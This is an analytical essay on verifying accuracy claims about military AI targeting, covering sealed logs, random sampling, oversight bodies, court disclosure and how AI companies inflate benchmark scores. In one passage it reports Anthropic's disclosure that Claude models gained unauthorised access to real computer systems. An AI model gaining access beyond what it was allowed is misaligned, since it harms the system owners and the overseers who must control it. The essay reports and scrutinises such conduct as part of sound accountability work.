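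Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tested a way to show that two objects are identical without recording what either looks like inside. Their detectors form bubbles when neutrons hit them. Before the inspection, the host country loads each detector with the negative of a genuine warhead's image. For example, where the warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles, the host preloads 700. The inspector randomly chooses which set of detectors to use on which warhead. If all the warheads are genuine, every detector ends up with about 1,200 bubbles, a flat picture that contains no information about the design.

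The random choice keeps the host from pairing a fake warhead with detectors prepared to match it. In one example with ten items, a cheating host would have a 19 per cent chance of passing one round and a lower chance of passing several. So far the team has demonstrated the method with aluminium and steel cubes.

The method also requires one warhead that the inspector already believes is genuine, such as one she picked from a deployed missile herself. Someone inspecting an AI system should likewise take the model's hash from a computer in a working targeting cell, since the vendor could supply a better model for the test than the one in use.

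The comparison with warheads is limited because matching hashes show only that two models are the same, not whether they work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful outcomes in advance.

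### A sealed log and a sample of 300

Inspectors could instead check what a system did in war. Suppose a military's software suggests 37,000 targets in a year. For each one, the military stores an entry with the time, the software version, the evidence, the analyst's decision and what happened next. It then adds random characters to the entry and hashes it. The random characters prevent anyone from guessing the entry's contents and checking the guess against the hash.

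The military next pairs up the hashes, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left. Cryptographers call this a Merkle tree. The military publishes only the last hash, preferably every day, so that nobody can rewrite the log after learning how a strike turned out. It can later prove that an entry was in the log by revealing that entry and 16 other hashes.

Cleared inspectors then draw 300 entries at random. Neither side should control the draw, so each could first publish the hash of a secret number. Both would then reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the entries.

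Suppose the inspectors draw 300 suggestions and find no errors. If 1 per cent of all suggestions were wrong, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent, and a higher error rate would make it even less likely. The inspectors can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives a good estimate of this upper limit.

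| Errors found in 300 entries | Error rate in the sample | 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 per cent | 1.0 per cent |
| 1 | 0.3 per cent | 1.6 per cent |
| 3 | 1 per cent | 2.6 per cent |
| 10 | 3.3 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
| 30 | 10 per cent | 13.3 per cent |

These limits would be almost the same for a log of 500,000 entries, so inspectors can learn a lot while leaving more than 99 per cent of it unread.

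### What no proof can supply

A hash can show that somebody changed a log entry, but not that somebody left one out. Suppose a system made 10,000 suggestions, 500 of them wrong, and officers kept 450 of the wrong ones out of the log. About 0.5 per cent of the logged suggestions would be wrong, and a sample of 300 would contain no errors about a fifth of the time. With the full log, that would practically never happen.

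To test whether the log is complete, inspectors could take strikes from records that other people keep, such as munitions inventories, flight records or Airwars' archive, and look for each one in the log. If 5 per cent of strikes were missing from the log, checking 60 strikes would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one omission. This test would not reveal whether the log left out suggestions that never led to a strike.

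The inspectors also need to be able to recognise errors. If they would notice only half of them, the true error rate could be about 2 per cent even if they found none in 300 entries. They will be unable to settle some cases and should report those separately. Reporting "no errors in 300" would be badly misleading if they could not establish who the target was in 60 of the entries.

Likewise, a proof of a test score doesn't show whether the judgements behind the score were right. Even a flawless proof of the Lavender check would show only that staff had marked 90 per cent of the sampled names as correct.

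Cryptography also cannot make a test representative. A proof is just as valid for a test on clear desert images as for one on the snow and jungle where Maven struggled. South and colleagues admit that a proven score is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A sample from the log can also include too few of the cases that matter. If only one suggestion in ten is a person and the rest are buildings or vehicles, a sample of 300 will include about 30 people. Finding no errors among those 30 would only put an upper limit of about 10 per cent on the error rate for people. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, the inspectors would have to check 300 suggestions of people and find no errors.

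### Who would do the checking

Many countries already have lawyers review new weapons. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but the US reviews its weapons under its own policy.

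These reviews are a weak check on accuracy claims. States do not have to publish them, and lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. A review also soon becomes outdated if developers update the software as often as Unit 8200 did in 2021. Lawyers could at least record the hash of the version they approved, so that an inspector could later check whether that version was the one in use.

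Inspectors general have better access to secret records and already know how to audit a military. But the law allows the defense secretary to stop an inquiry on national-security grounds, though Congress must then be told. President Trump also dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

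Congress once checked an agency's secret claims of success in detail. For a study of CIA interrogations, Senate Intelligence Committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of the agency's records. They examined 20 prominent successes that the CIA had credited to its harsh methods, and the committee found the claims wrong in fundamental respects. The CIA disputed many of the committee's conclusions. The study shows that legislators can test such claims without publishing the underlying files, but it took more than five years, and CIA employees searched the committee's computers during that time.

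By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals that could provide new evaluators, though none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

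All three are about frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models. Their evaluators might test the Claude model inside Maven, but probably not the target database that apparently still listed the Minab school as a military site, or a scoring system that a military built for itself. State laws have a similar gap. Shoker and Dorsey note that bills such as Illinois' SB 315 make companies evaluate "catastrophic risks", a category that has historically left out software that helps choose targets.

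Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to pay for independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres. They suggest MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which already do classified evaluations. Using them looks like the most practical way to test Maven itself, although both institutions depend on Pentagon money.

Oversight bodies cannot check the use of AI in strikes if nobody recorded where it was used. A law could require every strike file to include the software version, its output, what the approving officer saw and how long the officer spent reviewing it. Software could record most of this automatically. The European Union's AI Act already requires logging for high-risk systems, but it exempts military ones.

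Privacy International (2026) would go further and suspend decision-support systems for the use of force until rules and safeguards exist. A moratorium would prevent mistakes by unproven software but also remove whatever protection the software gives civilians, and nobody has measured that protection either.

### What courts can force into the open

Court cases about civilian software show how hard it is to compel disclosure even when no military secrets are involved. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) examines 24 disputes over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Courts declined to order the code's release in 21 of them. In one, a California court considered published validation studies sufficient. A New Jersey court that did order access noted that the program's developer had written six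 of the seven studies it was given.

Cen and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people challenging a system have to show why they need access, but often cannot do so without it. The New Jersey defendant had help from an earlier case, in which a court had ordered the release of a similar program's code. An audit of that program, FST, found that it left out some of the genetic data, a step missing from its documentation. This omission was later shown to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

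In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with disabilities challenged a formula that Idaho had used to cut their Medicaid budgets. The state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. After the court ordered its release, experts found that the state had discarded much of its data and built the formula on flawed records. The state's own tests had already shown problems. A military that has never measured its error rate would have no such results to release, so a duty to keep records has to come before any power to demand them.

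In military cases, the US government can invoke the state-secrets privilege to withhold evidence whose release would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established the modern form of the privilege in *United States v. Reynolds* in 1953, after the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force crash asked for the accident report. The Court accepted the government's claim without reading the report. The report became public decades later. It described mechanical problems and maintenance failures, and revealed little about the secret equipment on board. In 2005, a court refused to reopen the case, partly because even details about the aircraft might have been sensitive at the time of the original case.

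Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whom the NSA's SKYNET program ranked so highly, sued the government, believing he was on a list of people to be killed. A judge dismissed his claim in 2018 because a high score did not show that he was on such a list. She let another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, continue, but dismissed his case the following year after the government invoked state secrets. An appeals court later ruled that Kareem had not shown enough to sue at all. Zaidan faced the same catch-22, and the government could have withheld the list even if his case had gone further.

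Sealed logs and zero-knowledge proofs could give judges more options. Cen and colleagues argue that courts can often substitute one kind of access for another. A judge who could not order the release of a targeting file might still order someone with security clearance to inspect 300 random entries, and disclose only the number of errors.

### Speed, leaks and captured inspectors

Inspecting a log after the strikes delays none of them, which answers the objection supporters of fast deployment will raise that checks take time. Tests and legal reviews before deployment do cause delay. The inspection itself would be slow. If each of the 300 cases took ten working days, about 14 people would need a year to finish. Kane and Chaudhry write that a security clearance alone takes most of a year, so the military would need inspectors ready before a war. For an early warning, the inspectors could begin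 with 60 entries. If they found no errors among those, that would put an upper limit of about 5 per cent on the error rate.

A leaked entry could reveal an informant or an intercepted phone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists lack of political will and loss of privacy as likely barriers to inspections of military sites. These barriers would be much higher for foreign inspectors than for a country's own cleared staff. Maven already has more than 100,000 users, so giving 14 more people access to a small part of its records would add little to the risk of a leak.

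Capture is the more serious objection. Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center, warn that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on testing and overseeing technologies they profit from. A government can also weaken inspectors by cutting their staff. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025, according to Shoker and Dorsey.

Giving the inspectors fixed terms and a budget that the military does not control would help, as would testing them. A second team could secretly mix 20 known errors into the sample and count how many the inspectors catch. If they caught only 12, they would probably be missing two in five real errors as well. If they then found no other errors in the sample, the upper bound on the true error rate would be about 1.7 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

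## AI companies' reports on their own models

Like militaries, AI companies publish claims about their own systems, and some of those systems now help to choose targets. Anthropic's Claude became part of Maven in late 2024 and was the only AI model authorised for classified use until early 2026, according to Fortune (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said in September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". Anthropic and the Pentagon have argued in public and in court over what Claude can safely do, but neither has published an error rate for Claude's work in Maven.

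### Anthropic's warning about weapons

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its limits on military use and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the limits but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records that the company based its position on Claude's training and testing.

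On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive publicly argued that frontier AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He did not say how often Claude had failed in tests, or how reliable it would have to become.

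The Pentagon's replies were mostly about who should decide. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, but did want to use Claude for "all lawful purposes" (ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quoted an official who objected that it was unclear exactly which uses were banned and that the department could not negotiate each case with a supplier. Fortune reported that Michael called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex". The official's objection may be a good reason to refuse a supplier's limits, but none of these replies is evidence that Claude was reliable. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic in private that its concerns were "understandable".

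On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The war with Iran began the next day, while Claude was still in use in Maven. In August the California court ruled that the government's actions were illegal retaliation, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

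Amodei's warning is somewhat more believable because it cost Anthropic money. The Pentagon cancelled a contract worth up to $200 million, and TechSpot reports that Anthropic estimated its wider losses at hundreds of millions of dollars from cancelled, shortened or delayed contracts. But Anthropic also markets itself as the careful AI company, so the warning may have helped it with other customers. Its ban did not cover software that helps people choose targets. If those people spend 20 seconds on each suggestion, as one Israeli officer said he did with Lavender, the permitted use starts to closely resemble the forbidden one. Anthropic has published no reliability figure for either use.

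### What the supplier can see

Anthropic cannot see how Claude is used in a classified system. The military used a version called Claude Gov, which gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to those scores. The California court treated it as undisputed that the company cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model and can limit that use only by contract. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) describes a court filing in which the company said that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

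The Pentagon's case at first relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude after deployment. By August the Pentagon had backed away from that claim, and its remaining argument was about trust. A government lawyer told the court that the department needed its AI vendors to be "forthright and honest".

Anthropic and the Pentagon each have only part of the evidence. Anthropic has its own test results but doesn't know which summaries officers relied on or what happened afterwards. The Pentagon could find that out, but Kane and Chaudhry write that it relies on vendors' benchmarks. Anthropic told the court that outside the dispute over limits, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from its government customers. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because an officer who reads a fluent summary can't easily notice a fact that it leaves out.

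The two courts also described Claude's refusals differently. The appeals court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The California court discussed one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and traced it to the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Refusals can also distort an accuracy score. If a model refuses 10 of 100 tasks and gets 81 of the other 90 right, its maker can leave out the refusals and report 90 per cent accuracy, even though a user who needed all 100 answers got only 81 correct ones.

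Officials' praise has changed with their needs. In February, when Hegseth still wanted a deal, he told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". In September, after the department replaced Claude, Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok "way faster". Both men may have been sincere, and Claude's rivals had improved by then. But users' preferences and a model's speed don't show how accurate it is. Scientific American notes that every model has its own characteristic failures, so even a good measurement of Claude in Maven would not apply to the models that replaced it.

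### A guess of 5 to 8 per cent

The only public figure for what Claude added to the accuracy of targeting is a guess. It comes from a blog post of March 2026 by benvanroo, in *Measuring the Machines that Kill*. He worked around Project Maven from 2018 to 2020 and now runs Legion Intelligence, a defence AI company. He estimated how accurate each step was before language models arrived and how many percentage points a language model might add:

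| Step | Accuracy without a language model | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Identify objects and people | 80–85 per cent | 4–7 |
| Locate them | 85–90 per cent | 1–2 |
| Filter to lawful targets | 65–75 per cent | 5–10 |
| Prioritise | 75–80 per cent | 4–6 |
| Assign weapons and fire | 85–95 per cent | 0 |

He concluded that the total contribution was "probably 5-8%". He called the numbers illustrative and said no benchmark exists for Claude on military targeting. For some tasks, he took published scores for an older OpenAI model and raised them because Claude does better on general tests.

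It is also unclear how he got from the table to the total. A plain average of the five rows gives 2.8 to 5 points. To reach his total of 5 to 8, the identifying and filtering steps must be weighted much more heavily than the others, and he does not publish the weights. If one instead multiplies the midpoints, assuming that every step must succeed independently and that nobody corrects mistakes, the whole chain improves from about 35 to about 45 per cent. The same guesses can therefore give an improvement of 3 points or of 10, depending on how they are combined.

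In a follow-up, *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, benvanroo converted the estimate into lives saved. He assumed that 3 to 5 per cent of targeting decisions harm civilians and that a language model would prevent 5 to 8 per cent of those cases, which comes to about two to four per thousand decisions. In a campaign as large as the one in Iran, he wrote, that was "plausibly dozens of lives".

This step treats a gain in accuracy as an equal cut in harm. But if filtering improves from 70 to 75 per cent, errors fall by a sixth, from 30 to 25 in every hundred, which would make his estimate too low. Commanders also sometimes harm civilians they knew were there, and better filtering of targets would not change that, which would make the estimate too high. The estimate also leaves out new errors, including one he calls the "fluency trap", in which a language model may write a confident paragraph that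 hides the empty field or old date a database would have shown.

He discloses his business interest. Legion builds the software layer that connects and controls models, and he believes that the lasting value in defence AI lies there. A modest figure for Claude and his call for more AI to check targets both suit that view. His interest does not make the guess wrong, and he says that it needs empirical validation. He suggests that a research institute such as RAND run old targeting files with and without a language model and compare the errors. Until someone does, the figure of 5 to 8 per cent should not be presented as a finding.

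### What outside checks can reveal

Outsiders can often run a company's test of a civilian model themselves, but their result may differ from the company's even if both are honest. For example, a company might report that its model solved every puzzle in a public test using a set-up adapted for that model, while the same model solves only 70 per cent of them with the standard set-up.

Both scores would be genuine, but the perfect score would measure how well the model can do with software built around it, while the other would measure how it compares with other models under equal conditions. If a rival's model solved 80 per cent on the standard set-up, a reader who saw only the perfect score would wrongly rank the rival lower on that set-up. A military buyer would have to ask which set-up its contractor would install.

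A model's rank on benchmarks can also be a poor guide to how well it does a particular job. Suppose two models tie on an index of benchmarks, but when an employer tests both on its own tasks and grades the results by hand, one averages 80 per cent and the other 65. Another employer might judge the results differently and find a smaller gap or the opposite one, but the tie would still have hidden a large difference in at least one workplace. It could hide a similar difference in a targeting cell.

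Counting what a system finds can also mislead. Suppose a company uses AI to look for security flaws in other people's software and keeps a public ledger of the results. An outsider counts 200 flaws marked as fixed and 4,800 more that the company has reported to the software's maintainers, so only 4 per cent of the flaws would have led to a recorded fix.

The other 96 per cent would not necessarily be false alarms, because maintainers, many of them volunteers, might not have got round to them. A fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't, so these two counts alone would be consistent with almost any precision above 4 per cent. They would show that a large number of discoveries is a poor measure of how much safer software has become. Maven's thousand targets a day is also a count of discoveries, but no public record shows what happened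 to those targets.

### Two disputes from 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI said that its new model o3 had scored over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. No other model had passed 2 per cent. Within weeks it emerged that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and it scored about 10 per cent.

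Much of this gap had innocent explanations. OpenAI had let the December model use far more computing power per question, the released model was a different version tuned for speed, and Epoch used a newer set of problems. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower result, close to the one Epoch later found. So the claim was not false, but the product people could buy scored lower than the headline figure. Nobody outside OpenAI could have discovered this in the four months before the release.

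Meta had a similar dispute that April. Its model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta disclosed only in small print that the entry was an "experimental" version it had tuned for conversation. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) then reported that Meta had privately tried 27 variants on the leaderboard before the launch. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a Meta competitor, and LMArena disputed parts of their analysis. Rivals have a motive to find fault, but they also have the skills and data to do it, and no comparable group studies Maven.

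### The best of ten runs

Private tests matter because a company can use them to raise its published score without improving its model. For example, the maker of a model that is 80 per cent accurate could test it ten times, with 100 new questions each time, and publish only the best result.

With a true accuracy of 80 per cent and 100 test questions, luck gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points. The best of ten such scores is on average about 1.54 standard deviations above the true value, so the expected headline score is 80 + 1.54 × 4, or about 86 per cent. A single run would score 86 or more only about 8 per cent of the time, but at least one of ten runs would do so more than half the time. The best of 27 equally good variants would score about 88 per cent on average.

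The announcement could be true even though the company reported only the best of ten runs, since the model did score 86 per cent on a fair test of 100 questions. The usual margin of error doesn't correct for this selection, because it is calculated as if there had been only one run. A cryptographic proof of the score wouldn't correct for it either, because the proof could be valid for the best run without covering the other nine.

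Larger tests reduce this bias. With 1,000 questions per run, the best of ten runs would score about 82 per cent on average. Publishing the mean of all ten runs removes the bias, as does retesting on new questions.

Choosing among different tests has the same effect and is harder to spot. Two equally good models might each score higher on 10 of 20 benchmarks by luck, and each company could then publish the 10 it won. A military does the same if it runs several exercises and briefs Congress only on the one that went best, even if nobody means to mislead.

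### Self-reports that held up, or that hurt

A company's report on its own model can be useful if outsiders can check the results. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI had recruited the graders, three former medallists, but it also published the proofs. Any mathematician could look for mistakes without access to the model, and the result stood. The competition's own graders gave Google DeepMind the same score that summer. Outsiders could not check how many attempts OpenAI's model had needed.

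Companies also publish results that make them look bad. When OpenAI released o3, it reported that the model made up answers to 33 per cent of questions in a test about people, twice the rate of the older o1. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic refers to three incidents that it reported on 30 July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company planned an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models.

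A company's admissions of problems with its own models are more credible than its boasts, but they can also be selective. A company that expects a problem to become public anyway does better to announce it first. A report of three incidents shows only that there were at least three.

### How far the comparison with war goes

Most of the corrections in these cases were possible because people outside the company could use the model. Epoch could test o3 once OpenAI had released it, and LMArena's visitors could vote on the public version of Maverick. Outsiders cannot test Lavender, the models now in Maven, or models that a company keeps for itself, so AI companies' claims about unreleased models are the most similar to claims about military AI. Outsiders could test how well the public versions of ChatGPT and Grok summarise contradictory or outdated reports, but the results would be only a clue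 to how the military versions perform, because those may have different training, instructions and data.

Competition also discourages AI companies from exaggerating, because a company can expect its rivals to run the same test within days. An army's enemies have an even stronger motive to expose false claims, and they sometimes produce the decisive evidence, as Iran did with its video of the missile at Minab. But audiences have good reason to distrust an enemy's evidence, and the enemy cannot run the army's software.

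The law treats commercial and military claims about accuracy differently. In April 2025 American prosecutors and the securities regulator charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. They allege that he claimed the app completed more than 90 per cent of purchases automatically, when the true rate was effectively zero and workers abroad made the purchases by hand. Investors who lose money have a reason to sue and a right to see documents in court, while the family of a man killed by mistake in war will rarely get a hearing or see the records of his death.

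Securities law covers only statements that matter to investors, and a score that is true but flattering, such as the best of ten, may break no rule. It can also apply to claims about military AI. Palantir is a listed company, so its executives could face legal trouble for false statements to investors about Maven. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover triple damages from contractors who knowingly lie to get paid. Neither law would apply to a general who made the same claim at a press conference. An official who knowingly lies to Congress may be committing a crime, but a phrase such as "often more accurate" is too vague to prove false.

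### Four questions for any self-report

The cases suggest four questions: who chose the test, what the report omits, who could have contradicted it, and what consequences a false claim would have had. The table applies these questions to three of the claims.

| | o3: over 25 per cent on FrontierMath | Lavender: 90 per cent accurate | Claude: "not reliable enough" for autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
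| Who chose the test? | OpenAI, which had paid for it | The unit that developed the system | Anthropic |
| What is missing? | At first, OpenAI's funding of the test and its access to most of the problems | The sample size, the evidence that checkers used, and everyone the system did not flag | All test results |
| Who could contradict it? | Epoch, once OpenAI had released the model | Insiders who risk prison | The Pentagon, which could test Claude before using it |
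| What would a false claim cost? | Reputation, and possibly legal trouble with investors | Probably nothing, while the check stayed secret | The contracts that Anthropic lost by making it |

The first question covers the definition of success as well as the choice of examples. The US Army's success rate for Patriot depended on whether a deflected Scud counted as a success, and Lavender's accuracy rate depended on who counted as affiliated with Hamas. In both cases, the people who ran the test also defined a correct result.

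Some answers deserve more weight than others. A test the company chose itself can still be convincing if outsiders can repeat it, as they could with o3. Serious consequences for lying help less if nobody can detect the lie. For a secret system, the third question is therefore usually the one to start with.
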